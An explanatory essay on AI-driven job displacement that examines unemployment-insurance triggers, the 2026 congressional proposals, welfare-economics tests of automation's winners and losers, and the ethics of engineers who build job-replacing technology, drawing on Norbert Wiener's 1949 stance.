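The first 13 weeks would also become available if the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average of the past year. For that to happen, 850,000 more people would have to be unemployed.

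### When a single occupation shrinks

Suppose 3 million Americans work in one occupation and software eliminates a third of their jobs over two years. Employers lay off a million people, or about 42,000 a month. If each of them takes six months to find work, about 250,000 are unemployed at any one time, and national unemployment rises from 4.0 to about 4.15 percent. If the search takes a year, about 500,000 are unemployed at any one time, and the national rate rises to about 4.3 percent.

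Neither increase would set off the half-point trigger, let alone the one at 5.5 percent. Yet a worker who needs a year to find a job would use up 26 weeks of benefits halfway through her search. Some other workers would stop looking, which would lower the unemployment rate. If employers cut half of the jobs by not hiring, the rate would rise even less.

A state trigger would extend benefits if the lost jobs were concentrated in one state. In a state with a labour force of 2 million, an occupation with 120,000 workers might lose 40,000 of them. If at least 30,000 were still unemployed on average over three months, the state's unemployment rate would rise from 4 to 5.5 percent, and unemployed workers there could draw another 13 weeks of benefits. Call centres and factories sometimes employ that large a share of a local workforce. Accountants and designers work almost everywhere, so losses among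 them would barely raise any one state's rate.

A trigger for each occupation would be better targeted but harder to run. The monthly household survey includes too few people in most occupations to give a reliable rate, and most states' payroll records do not list what workers do. Job titles also change as software takes over tasks, so officials could easily mistake a new title for a lost job.

*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes a tax on corporate shares that would be triggered by an index of job disruption. The plan could become law now and would have no effect unless the job losses came. Such an index could combine several measures of disruption, but someone would have to decide how to weight them. *Worker Relief And Security Act Specs*, a pandemic proposal from the Office of Representative Beyer, would have restarted emergency benefits whenever the president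 declared a new COVID-19 emergency. A trigger like that doesn't depend on statistics, but an administration that wants AI to spread quickly might be slow to declare an emergency about it.

The alternative is permanent support that needs no trigger. Wage insurance open to anyone who takes a lower-paid job after a layoff would reach the workers in this example from the first month, whatever the unemployment rate.

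### Senator Wyden's bill

Wyden released a new plan on 23 October 2026, this time mainly because of AI. The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would raise unemployment benefits, extend them during recessions and pay an allowance to people unemployment insurance does not cover. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), a separate bill would tax data centre operators to fund help for workers.

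Most news coverage focused on longer benefits. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. The 2025 version of the bill would have added 52 weeks, for a total of 78. Under either version, unemployment would first have to more than double. In the past eighty years, the national rate has reached 8.5 percent only in the recessions of 1975, the early 1980s, 2008–09 and 2020 and their aftermath.

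The permanent changes would matter more in an ordinary year. The Senate Finance Committee's draft *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits worth 75 percent of former earnings, up to a maximum no lower than two thirds of the state's average wage. A clerk who earned $1,000 a week in a state where the average is $1,200 would receive $750 a week, or $19,500 over 26 weeks. The least generous kind of state in the earlier example would pay her $1,800 in total.

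Two other parts address gaps that AI might widen. A programme called Transition Wages would support people displaced by technology while they retrain. Blake writes that this support would last up to 26 additional weeks, though she also cites a report of income support lasting up to two years. Officials would have to decide whether technology caused each layoff, and nobody qualified for TAA in its first seven years because of a similar test. The jobseeker's allowance would not require this proof. The 2025 version paid $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500, and was open to people entering the labour market for the first time, which makes it one of the few proposals that would help graduates who haven't been hired.

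The bill's history is evidence of how slowly such changes come. Wyden and Michael Bennet published a first draft in April 2021. Ulin wrote at the time that it already included the 26-week minimum, the 75 percent rate and up to 52 weeks in a downturn. The senators introduced the reform as a bill in October 2023 (Office of Senator Bennet, *Bennet, Wyden, Beyer, Colleagues Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance*, 2023) and again in July 2025. The 2025 bill has made no progress since the day it was introduced, according to congress.wiki.

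The 2026 version is still a draft without a bill number. Blake thinks it is unlikely to get through a committee that Republicans control. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again. Even if the act became law, states would have until January 2028 to meet its minimum standards.

### Other proposals of 2026

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that Congress has received a series of bills about AI and jobs, many of which would create training programmes. Researchers have proposed other plans.

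| Proposal | What it would change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden) | Higher and longer benefits, wages during retraining, an allowance for people without insurance | Draft, October 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | A federal trust fund for workers, paid for by companies that gain most from AI | Introduced, September 2026 |
| Ready to Work Act (Van Hollen) | Paid jobs for the long-term unemployed | Introduced, September 2026 |
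| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Hawley and Warner) | Regular reports from large employers on jobs lost to AI | Introduced, November 2025 |
| Transition insurance (Litan) | Insurance for workers against disruption from AI | Researcher's plan |
| Solidarity Insurance (Hertel-Fernandez) | Unions would run unemployment benefits and retraining | Researcher's plan |

Senator Mark Kelly's bill is the broadest of these after Wyden's. Its fund would support workers, jobseekers and communities, according to *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026). Chris Van Hollen's bill addresses long-term unemployment, when benefits have usually run out. It would create temporary paid jobs for the 2 million Americans who have been out of work longest, according to *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*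 (Brown, 2026).

Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out a costed plan for protecting workers from disruption caused by AI. The cost of any such insurance depends mainly on how many people lose their jobs.

Ordinary wage insurance funded by a fixed payroll tax would run short in the years when workers needed it most, unless the fund had built up reserves or could borrow. About 1.1 million long-tenured workers are displaced in an average recent year. If two thirds find new jobs and half of those jobs pay less, about 370,000 people could claim. At the $5,600 per recipient that wage insurance cost under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a rough estimate is that the program would cost $2 billion a year. It would cost about $6 billion if displacement tripled, and more if pay in the new jobs fell further.

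The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, wants the government to have unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Denmark's unemployment insurance funds grew out of its unions, and many still have close ties to them. A union may hear of planned layoffs before a state office does, and it could adapt courses without waiting for a new law. Running benefits would also give workers a reason to join, which is one of Hertel-Fernandez's aims. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. Unions would need staff and offices in places where they now have neither, so the plan could take years to carry out and would help little in a sudden wave of layoffs.

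The bill by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner would collect data but provide no money. Large companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left empty. The last figure would be especially useful because no official count covers jobs that employers choose not to fill.

The weakness of requiring employers to report layoffs caused by automation is that they would judge the cause themselves. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and none of the hundreds of notices filed in the first few months answered yes. Meanwhile, firms across the country were publicly naming AI as a reason for job cuts. Firms would have reason to understate their numbers if a report could lead to a tax or bad publicity, and might overstate them if it brought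 extra help for their former staff. Payroll records that listed each worker's occupation would be harder to distort.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

People who want action now argue that uncertainty about AI is a reason to prepare. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* calls uncertainty "no excuse" for failing to pass policies that could help workers today. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants Washington to start planning because "disruption is coming". The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects endorsements for his bill. In one, Jason Goldman, a former White House technology official, recalls that policy on internet platforms arrived years after the consequences did.

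This case is convincing for anything that takes a long time to build. A state cannot replace its benefits computer during a surge of claims, for example. Adopting a trigger early also costs almost nothing if the losses never come. But the permanent parts of Wyden's bill would cost money every year, so they need a justification that does not depend on AI. The Economic Policy Institute offers one when it argues for reducing the harm of losing a job for any reason.

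Others would wait until it is clearer who needs help. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI will affect work unevenly, so policies should be targeted and adaptable rather than sweeping. TAA's first seven years support this view, because Congress wrote the eligibility rules before it knew whom imports would hurt, and no one qualified. But Congress took another five years to correct those rules. A targeted policy adapts only if someone can change it without a new law.

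Solon and Gramm oppose any expansion of the safety net. They write that past programmes did little for workers moving to new jobs and raised costs for society, and that a larger safety net could idle millions of people. The trials support their criticism of some training schemes but not of wage insurance. Their warning about idleness applies more to the $600 supplement, which paid many people more than they had earned at work, than to benefits worth half or three quarters of former pay. But economists found that the supplement made people only slightly less likely to find jobs while so many businesses were closed.

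Some steps would be worthwhile whether or not AI displaces many people. Wyden and the Republican senator Mike Crapo introduced a bill in 2024 to reduce fraud and make benefits easier to claim. Another bill would let states offer basic job-search help before they approve a claim (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). Approval typically takes weeks even in normal times.

Trials can also begin before anyone knows how much displacement to expect. Gina Raimondo, a former governor of Rhode Island, says in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* that "government moves slowly" and that elected officials have little reason to take risks. She wants charitable money to pay for much of the testing of new apprenticeships, wage support and tax incentives for firms that retrain staff instead of dismissing them. A state that began such a trial in 2027 and followed people for two years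 would have its first results in about 2030.

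## When a gain to many justifies a loss to a few

Safety nets rarely replace everything displaced workers lose, and many of those workers get little or nothing. Automation can therefore leave a few people much worse off while making many others slightly better off. Asking who is responsible has little point until it is clear whether those made worse off have a legitimate complaint.

### Winners who could compensate losers

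Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any automation meets that standard. In 1939, the British economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, recounts Kaldor's example, the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. Kaldor thought an economist needed to show only that the rest of the country could make up the landowners' losses and still gain. He considered it "a political question" whether the landowners should actually be compensated.

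Sen, in *Discipline of CBA*, calls tests of whether the winners could compensate the losers "either redundant or unconvincing". They are redundant if the winners do pay, because then nobody has lost and the change is a Pareto improvement anyway, and unconvincing if the winners don't, because the losers are no better off for the fact that the winners could have paid. Trade with China may well have passed such a test in the United States, since there is a small national gain in some models, yet most of the displaced factory workers got no help from the programme that Congress had created for them.

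Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, recognized that winners seldom compensate losers and wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think that losers always deserved compensation, but he wanted economists to judge each reform together with a plan for compensating the losers, and to reject the reform if the taxes needed to fund the payments would waste more than it gained.

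A change and its reversal can also both pass the test, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Ann has two coats and Ben has one loaf of bread. A change leaves Ann with one coat and Ben with two loaves. Ben could give Ann a loaf and still have as much as before, and she would rather have a coat and a loaf than two coats, so the change passes. If the change were reversed, Ann would have two coats again. She could give one to Ben and still have the other, and he would rather have a coat and a loaf than two loaves, so the reversal passes too.

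According to Feldman, this problem does not arise if relative prices stay the same. It is therefore unlikely to matter when one firm automates one department, but it could matter when automation spreads across a whole economy, because that would make some things far cheaper and leave others scarce.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer installs software that takes over the work of 100 employees. Each earned $40,000 a year and earns $10,000 less the next year. The insurer passes its savings on to 100,000 customers, who each have an income of $50,000 and save $20 on their premiums.

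Workers' loss: 100 × $10,000 = $1,000,000

Customers' gain: 100,000 × $20 = $2,000,000

The gain is double the loss. If each customer paid $10 in compensation, the workers would lose nothing and every customer would still be $10 better off, so the project passes the Kaldor-Hicks test.

An extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person than to a richer one, so adding up dollars gives too little weight to people on low incomes, as the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains. Economists can correct for this by converting each person's income into utility, a measure of well-being, before adding.

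A common choice of utility function is the natural logarithm of income. A 1 percent rise in income then adds the same utility at any income level.

Each worker loses ln(40,000) − ln(30,000) = 0.288, so 100 workers lose 28.8

Each customer gains ln(50,020) − ln(50,000) = 0.0004, so 100,000 customers gain 40.0

The project still passes, though the gain is now only about 1.4 times the loss.

Another possibility is to set utility equal to −1/income. An extra dollar is then worth a quarter as much to someone with twice the income, compared with half as much under logarithms. The results are tiny fractions, so the figures below are multiplied by a billion, which does not affect the comparison.

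Each worker loses 1/30,000 − 1/40,000, or 8,333 units, so 100 workers lose 833,333

Each customer gains 1/50,000 − 1/50,020, or 7.997 units, so 100,000 customers gain 799,680

The project now fails, but only by about 4 percent.

Suppose next that the customers pay half of the workers' loss. That costs $500,000, or $5 per customer. Each worker now loses $5,000 instead of $10,000, and each customer gains $15 instead of $20. Although the total gain in dollars is the same as before, the project passes easily:

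| How the project is judged | Workers' loss | Customers' gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Passes |
| Logarithm of income | 28.8 | 40.0 | Passes |
| −1/income | 833,333 | 799,680 | Narrowly fails |
| −1/income, customers pay half the loss at once | 357,143 | 599,820 | Passes |
| −1/income, customers pay the same amount later | 555,556 | 599,660 | Narrowly passes |

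In the last row, the payment comes after the workers' earnings have recovered. A payment of $5,000 is worth 4,762 units to a worker while she is living on $30,000, but only 2,778 once she is earning $40,000 again. The delay reduces the project's net benefit from about 243,000 units to 44,000.

This assumes she cannot borrow against the payment, as in Beraja and Zorzi's model. It also leaves out what she may have done to get through the bad year, such as selling her house or retiring early, which a later cheque cannot undo. Kanbur (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, calls it "cold comfort" to tell an unemployed person that a job will turn up in five years.

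### Which formula to use, and who gets the savings

The two formulas differ only in the elasticity of marginal utility, the number that sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. It is 1 for logarithms and 2 for −1/income. Without compensation, the insurer's project passes at any elasticity up to about 1.9. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, British officials' guide to comparing present and future benefits, uses a value of 1 and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5, and the project would pass at all three.

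Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that nobody can infer the estimates from people's behaviour without strong assumptions. For example, researchers often base them on how much people dislike financial risk. But buying insurance shows only that someone prefers a certain outcome to a gamble, not how much better her life would be with more money. Hammitt concludes that the weights have to be a matter of judgement.

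Leaving the weights out does not avoid that judgement because, as Hicks pointed out, counting everyone's dollar equally is one system of weights among many. In the UK, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) includes effects on distribution in a project's social value. The US government endorsed weighting in 2023 but withdrew that guidance in 2025.

The choice of formula often matters less than who receives the savings. Suppose the insurer keeps its prices unchanged and pays the $2 million to 100 shareholders, each with an income of $500,000. The project still passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, but with logarithmic utility the shareholders gain only 3.9 units while the workers lose 28.8. *The Impact of Robotics and Automation on Working Conditions and Employment* (Pham, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018), an article by roboticists, suggests that who owns the robots may be "the decisive question". Competition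 between insurers would pass some of the savings on to customers, and many shares belong to pension funds, so real cases usually fall in between.

### Priority for the worse off

Utilitarians count an improvement in well-being equally whoever receives it, while prioritarians give it more weight the worse off the recipient is. In Hammitt's notation, a utilitarian adds up everyone's utility u, and a prioritarian adds up g(u), where g rises more and more slowly as u increases.

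Either view could lead to the calculation above, in which the project fails. A utilitarian might use −1/income because she thinks money quickly loses value as people get richer. A prioritarian might think well-being follows the logarithm of income, so u = ln(income), but choose g(u) = −e^(−u) to give extra weight to people who are worse off. Since −e^(−ln(income)) equals −1/income, both would reject the project, but for different reasons.

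Priority for the worse off does not always favour displaced workers. If the insurer replaced 100 analysts whose pay fell from $100,000 to $90,000, their total loss measured by −1/income would be about 111,000 units, and the customers' gain would be seven times as large. Generative AI affects many well-paid office workers, so in some cases a prioritarian should be more willing to accept displacement than someone who counts only dollars.

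### Small gains to many people

Under the −1/income measure, it takes 1,042 customers who each save $20 to outweigh one worker who loses $10,000. The insurer has 1,000 customers for every displaced worker, so its project fails the test. With a few thousand more customers it would pass, though the workers would be no better off. Some people think the decision should instead depend on how much each individual stands to lose. Each worker has a serious complaint about losing a quarter of her income, whereas no customer would have much of a complaint about paying an extra $20, and adding customers doesn't make any one customer's complaint stronger.

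Kanbur has a related worry about changes that help some poor people and hurt others. He imagines a reform that makes one poor person better off by 100 and another, equally poor, worse off by 30. A more expensive version would give each of them 30. The net gain is 70 in the first version and 60 in the second, but Kanbur prefers the second because it does not make a poor person poorer. He does not object to weighing a rich person's loss against a poor person's gain.

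Taken strictly, this would block nearly every change, since almost any policy makes some poor person worse off. Kanbur proposes combining reforms with compensation, and ideally with a general safety net that keeps everyone above a minimum income whatever the cause of their loss. With that net, he argues, governments could judge most projects by their total gain. But it would have to be generous to help the insurer's workers, who still earn $30,000 and would probably be above the minimum.

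People willing to add up small gains can reply that everyone benefits from automation elsewhere. Suppose the same 100,000 people live through 500 projects like the insurer's. Each person saves $10,000 as a customer. The projects also cause 50,000 job losses, and if these fell at random, each person's expected loss as a worker would be $5,000. Someone who did not know what job she would have might gladly accept those odds. In practice, job losses hit the same towns and occupations repeatedly, so some people lose several times over while others only gain.

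### Legitimate expectations

A clerk who has spent twenty years at an insurer may have bought a house nearby and passed up other careers because the job seemed secure. If the insurer encouraged her to rely on the job, she can say that the company owes her something, even if she is not poor and the automation project's total benefits are large.

Hicks mentions the hard-headed reply that people should have allowed for such risks, which he thought was probably decisive for ordinary changes that raise productivity, such as inventions. The reply is more persuasive for people who could have foreseen the machines. Few of the weavers who took up the handloom in the 1810s could have guessed what power looms would do to their trade, and a clerk who began work in 2005 had even less reason to expect software that could read a claim. She also could not have bought insurance against it, and there is no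 sign that her wages included extra pay for the risk.

Advance notice can reduce this kind of harm without stopping the change. In *Ethics and automation*, Mayor describes two sets of closures at Nokia. In 2008, after a record profit, the company closed a phone factory in Bochum, Germany. Employees arrived for work to find the gates locked and had to go to a nearby arena, where they learned that their jobs were moving abroad. Protests and boycotts followed. When Nokia restructured its phone business in 2011, it told workers months ahead and let them help design the support, which included other jobs at Nokia, training and grants. Automation caused neither change, and people lost their jobs in both, but the later group had time to make other plans.

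Appeals to expectations mainly support the claims of people who already have jobs. A school leaver whom no insurer will hire had no particular job to rely on, so her claim is weak on this view. But a prioritarian might put her first, because she may well be worse off than a displaced clerk with savings.

### Losing out to a competitor

Another view is that displacement may be sad but usually wrongs nobody. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859). Anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment. Mill thought society is better off if people pursue their aims without worrying about this, so it grants disappointed competitors no legal or moral right to be spared. Society should intervene only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. This applies even when the losers had a "reasonable hope" of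 success, which would cover the school leaver as well as the clerk.

If Mill is right, the insurer's customers do nothing wrong by choosing a cheaper policy, and the insurer does nothing wrong by offering one. The clerk has enjoyed the same freedom whenever she bought something that had come to need less labour to make. But Mill's exception for treachery arguably applies to an employer that promises clerks their jobs are safe so that they will help train the software, and then dismisses them.

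One weakness of the comparison is that people who sit an examination know some of them will fail, while the clerk took a job without agreeing to compete with software. Yet every employee depends to some extent on customers who are free to go elsewhere, and if workers had a right to be spared all such losses, any established trade could block its replacement.

Mill did think displaced workers were owed something. A decade earlier, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, he had rejected the claim that machinery can never hurt workers as a class. He describes a farmer who spends 2,000 quarters (an old measure) of corn on labourers and harvests 2,400, for a profit of 400. The farmer then puts half of his corn into a permanent improvement of the land and afterwards needs only half as many labourers. Even if the harvest falls to 1,500, he can recover the 1,000 he now spends on labour and keep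 500. He is richer, but he spends only half as much on labour.

Mill believed that workers as a whole seldom suffered in this way, because owners usually introduced machines gradually and paid for them out of growing savings. He thought workers would benefit in the long run, but that governments still had a duty to reduce the harm to people living through the change. If machinery ever spread fast enough to seriously reduce the funds that supported workers, he said, legislators should slow it down. Even when total employment did not fall, they should look after the workers who were "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity".

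These positions are compatible. A displaced weaver has no right to stop a competitor from using a power loom, but he does have a claim on his government's help. *On Liberty* allows for this, because Mill defends free trade there for its results, not as a matter of individual liberty. A government that wanted to slow automation would therefore have to show that this would bring better results, which the economic models are also meant to show.

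### What workers lose besides income

Many people also get companionship, a daily routine and a sense of being useful from their jobs. A claims clerk who is proud of spotting mistakes that everyone else missed may lose the chance to use that skill, even if her next job pays as well. The worked example leaves out these losses. With logarithmic utility, the insurer's project would fail if they were as bad for each worker as losing about another $3,200 of income, which is less than a third of what she loses in pay.

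Some displaced workers also gain free time, which Levy Yeyati's model counts as a benefit. But that time is probably worth less to someone who did not choose it and is worried about the rent.

People who keep their jobs can also be worse off. Pham and colleagues cite an undercover journalist at an Amazon warehouse where robots brought shelves to the workers. He had nine seconds to handle each item and a target of 300 items an hour, and the machines set his pace. This is one person's account, and other warehouses may differ, but an analysis of jobs and pay alone would leave out this kind of loss.

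Some jobs harm the people who do them. Welding can irritate the eyes and lungs and contribute to heart disease and cancer. According to Pham and colleagues, robots have greatly reduced these health problems in car factories. A welder who moves to a safer job at slightly lower pay may be better off overall, but one who cannot find another job may not be.

### The cost of delay

If the insurer waits a year to install its software, its customers lose $2 million in savings, twice the $1 million it would cost to compensate all the workers in full. The delay also helps the workers only if they can use the extra year to find other work, retrain, save or retire. Still, if nobody will compensate them, delay may be their only protection. They may need it more if they have to compete with other displaced workers for the same limited help.

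When work is dangerous, delaying automation to protect some workers' jobs harms others. Suppose a company has 2,000 welders, and each year the fumes give one in every thousand a fatal illness. Putting off robots for five years would lead to about ten deaths. A fair assessment of the delay has to count those deaths as well as the jobs saved.

The same is true in medicine. Imagine a hospital that examines 100,000 scans a year and could use software to find 50 cancers that its staff would miss. If it waits two years to avoid redundancies, 100 patients will be diagnosed late, and some will die because of the delay. Each of these patients may lose far more than a displaced employee would. Someone who refuses to let thousands of $20 savings outweigh a clerk's livelihood therefore has strong reason to put the patients first. The hospital could install the software at once and pay to keep or compensate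 its staff.

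## Whether engineers share responsibility for displacement

In 1949, the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to help a company automate its factories because he expected automatic factories to cause mass unemployment. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had recently founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Noble's *Forces of Production* identifies the company as General Electric. Two of its staff had invited Wiener to lecture that spring, and one had also asked for his advice on automatic controls.

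In August, Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, and gave the union the technical advice that the company had wanted. In the letter, published online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he described a small, cheap, fast computer that would control machinery using readings from instruments such as thermometers and photocells. A factory could adapt the computer to a new job by changing its instructions. Wiener thought this would lead to "the factory without employees" and guessed that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers into the armed forces.

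Wiener did not think refusing was enough, because other people would soon offer industry the same obvious idea. He suggested that the union might help produce the machines and keep the profits for workers, or try to suppress the machines, and he promised to support either policy without payment. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would look for a company that treated its workers well, though he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough to keep control of the technology.

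### What came of the letter

Wiener's *I Am a Mathematician* (1956) describes his earlier attempts to interest two union officials, who were friendly but would not pass his ideas on to their members. Reuther understood the problem and was willing to publicise it in the union's journals. The Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists correspondence between Reuther and Wiener from 1949 to 1952. By 1955, the union's bargaining conference had its own report on automation, which the journal *Computers and Automation* (1955) printed. But the union did not go into making automatic machinery, and General Electric did not need Wiener to pursue automation. According to Noble, a 1946 magazine article about factories without workers had already inspired one of the company's own engineers, who tried several ways of automating machine tools.

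Wiener also warned managers. According to Time, he told a business dinner that automatic factories might arrive too quickly for society to provide for the people they replaced. Another speaker, the public administration expert Luther Gulick, expected machines to replace 7.5 million workers in ten years. An executive of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, answered that people always adopt new tools gradually. Wiener later recalled a Remington Rand executive supporting him on both the technology and its social problems. If this was the same man, Wiener remembered him as more worried than he sounded in Time's account.

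The crisis Wiener predicted did not come, and US unemployment was below 4 percent from 1966 to 1969, near the end of the period he had given. The online essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* argues that he relied too heavily on one persuasive argument and overlooked how economies adjust. It also cites an estimate that more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. Some readers replied that Wiener had been thinking of machines that could replace human judgement, which hardly existed yet. That is a fair defence of his reasoning, though the date in his letter was still wrong.

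Wiener's prediction about a single trade was more accurate. According to Adamson, in *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, he warned the typographers' union that machines would take over its members' work within a generation, and they did. Wiener's critics made mistakes too. Time's *AUTOMATION* reports a speech in which Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, called fears of automation "just plain silly" and pointed out that the number of telephone operators had risen by 79 percent in the 1940s, despite dial telephones. But AT&T's operator workforce had peaked at the end of that decade.

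By 1956, Wiener was more hopeful. Fewer young Americans wanted unskilled factory work, and the armed forces had trained many of them as technicians, so he thought factory workers might move up into maintenance and programming. He still believed that displacement would be catastrophic if it was "sudden and uncompensated".

### Inventing a machine and installing one

Few writers on engineering ethics have asked whether an individual engineer should work on technology that replaces workers. In *A Roboticist's Guide to the Engineering Ethics of Job Automation*, Marshall (2023) separates the decision whether to develop new technology that can replace workers from the decision whether to use existing technology to automate jobs, and considers both in light of three traditions in moral philosophy.

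Aristotle's ethics is based on what a person of good character would do. Marshall argues that a truthful roboticist would face up to the harm that automation causes, and that a suitably ambitious one would want to succeed, but not regardless of the harm to others. She would also need prudence, the ability to foresee where her choices lead. He concludes that she would avoid work on job-replacing technology except in unusual circumstances. She might also campaign for policies that protect workers.

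This conclusion depends on what she finds when she looks honestly. If her robot would spare welders from toxic fumes, a prudent and courageous engineer might well build it. Under Aristotle's approach, she has good reason to find out who would gain and who would lose, but she can't assume in advance that the losses will matter more.

Immanuel Kant's test is to state the principle behind an action, which he called a maxim, and ask whether one could want everyone to follow it. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay it fails the test. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and making one would no longer get anyone a loan.

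Marshall applies Kant's test to the maxim "I will work to create technology that eliminates jobs". If everybody followed it, all jobs would eventually disappear, including the roboticist's own, and she could not want that because she needs work. He then uses another version of the test, which asks whether the maxim could be a law of nature, and argues that a species could not have a law that made most of its members poorer. He concludes that, without a universal basic income or something similar, a roboticist has a duty not to develop new job-replacing technology.

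Using existing technology passes the test, in his view, because it cannot eliminate every job.

### The wording of the maxim

Marshall doubts that his maxim best describes what a roboticist does. The maxim "I will create technology that increases wealth and income for its owners" could describe the same work, and he thinks it would pass. He leaves readers to find a better one.

Another problem with his first argument is that a practice is not necessarily wrong just because it would end if everyone took part. If every doctor worked to wipe out malaria, there would eventually be none left to treat, but that is no objection to treating it. False promises are different because the person making one relies on other people's trust while helping to destroy that trust. A roboticist does not rely on others in this way, since she can automate a job whether or not other people keep theirs.

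The argument from a law of nature is better, but it depends on automation making most people poorer, which current evidence does not show. The studies of robots and Chinese imports found serious losses for particular workers and places, while most people probably gained a little through lower prices. If machines could do nearly all work and only their owners received the income, Marshall's premise would be true and his conclusion much more persuasive.

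Marshall's rule is also oddly stricter about inventing automation than about installing it. A clerk loses her job when an insurer installs software, not when a researcher discovers a method that might make it possible. The installer usually knows which department will shrink, while the researcher may not know which industry will use her work. Lehr and Restrepo's model also gives more reason for caution about adoption than about research, because in it taxing automation is better than slowing invention. New technology soon becomes existing technology, so work that Marshall's rule forbids one year could be allowed a few years later.

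A more accurate maxim would include the engineer's purpose and what she does about the side effects. The engineer who builds claims software wants insurance to cost less. She cannot treat the loss of jobs as an accident, because most of the savings come from no longer paying clerks. But her purpose does not require the clerks to end up poorer, since the insurer would save just as much if they all found equally good jobs the next day.

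The engineer's maxim could therefore be "I will automate work to make useful things cheaper, and do what I reasonably can for the people who lose by it". Everyone could follow that without contradiction. "I will automate work and ignore what happens to the people who did it" is harder to accept, because she may need help herself if a machine takes her job. On this reading, Kant's test supports a duty to reduce the harm but does not generally forbid automation.

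Kant's ethics forbids deception. An engineer who helps an employer trick clerks into training the software that will replace them takes part in something close to Kant's example of the false promise.

Utilitarians judge an action by its effects on everyone's happiness. Marshall gives the example of an engineer who goes home without putting away the tools in a shared laboratory. He saves a little time, but his colleagues have to search for what they need. If he leaves early to meet his favourite author, his happiness might outweigh their annoyance, but this is less likely if the queue is probably too long for him to reach the front. To apply this method to automation, an engineer has to estimate how much each person would gain or lose, and how likely each gain or loss is. The insurer's project in the previous section could pass or fail this test, depending on who received the savings.

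A utilitarian would also ask what would happen if the engineer refused. If someone else built the same software, her refusal would not help the clerks.

### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

According to Marshall, the philosopher Michele Loi believes that job-replacing technology lowers workers' standard of living overall and that people have a duty to be careful about introducing it. But Loi holds that individual roboticists have no responsibility to hold back, because doing so would probably make little difference. Marshall objects that Loi offers little analysis to support this claim and may be contradicting major ethical theories.

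How much difference a refusal makes depends on who takes over the work.

Suppose an engineer refuses to work on the insurer's software from the previous section, which will cost 100 clerks $10,000 each, and an equally good engineer replaces her the next morning. The clerks still lose $1 million in total and she loses her salary, so if only results matter, she had no reason to refuse.

People who think responsibility depends on more than results will reject the argument that engineers aren't responsible because someone else would have built the same software. A hired thief is still guilty even if another thief was available. But this objection works only if the act itself is wrong, as stealing is, and building useful software usually isn't.

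Perfect substitutes are also rare in a whole labour market. When some engineers refuse a kind of work, companies have to offer more to attract others, and at the higher price they buy less of it. If the refusals are a small share of the workforce, the effect is roughly

fall in engineers doing the work = number who refuse × D / (D + S)

where S is the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in pay increases the supply of other engineers, and D is the percentage by which it reduces the number companies want. If S is 2 and D is 1, ten refusals reduce the number of engineers doing the work by about three. These values are only an illustration, but the effect is zero only if companies can find unlimited replacements at the same pay, or will pay anything to fill the posts.

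AI may make engineers themselves easier to replace. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (2025) warns that replacing engineers with computer systems may make companies less sensitive to unethical behaviour, because they lose people who could criticise or expose it.

Suppose the insurer needs three months to find a replacement. Its customers, who would have saved $2 million a year, lose $500,000 in savings. In dollars, the delay does more good than harm only if at least 50 of the 100 clerks can use the extra time to find other work and avoid the loss completely. With the −1/income formula from the previous section, which gives more weight to losses at lower incomes, 24 would be enough.

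Clerks who know what is coming might manage that in three months. If the engineer resigns quietly, however, the clerks will not know they have gained any time, and the delay will help them less than if someone had warned them.

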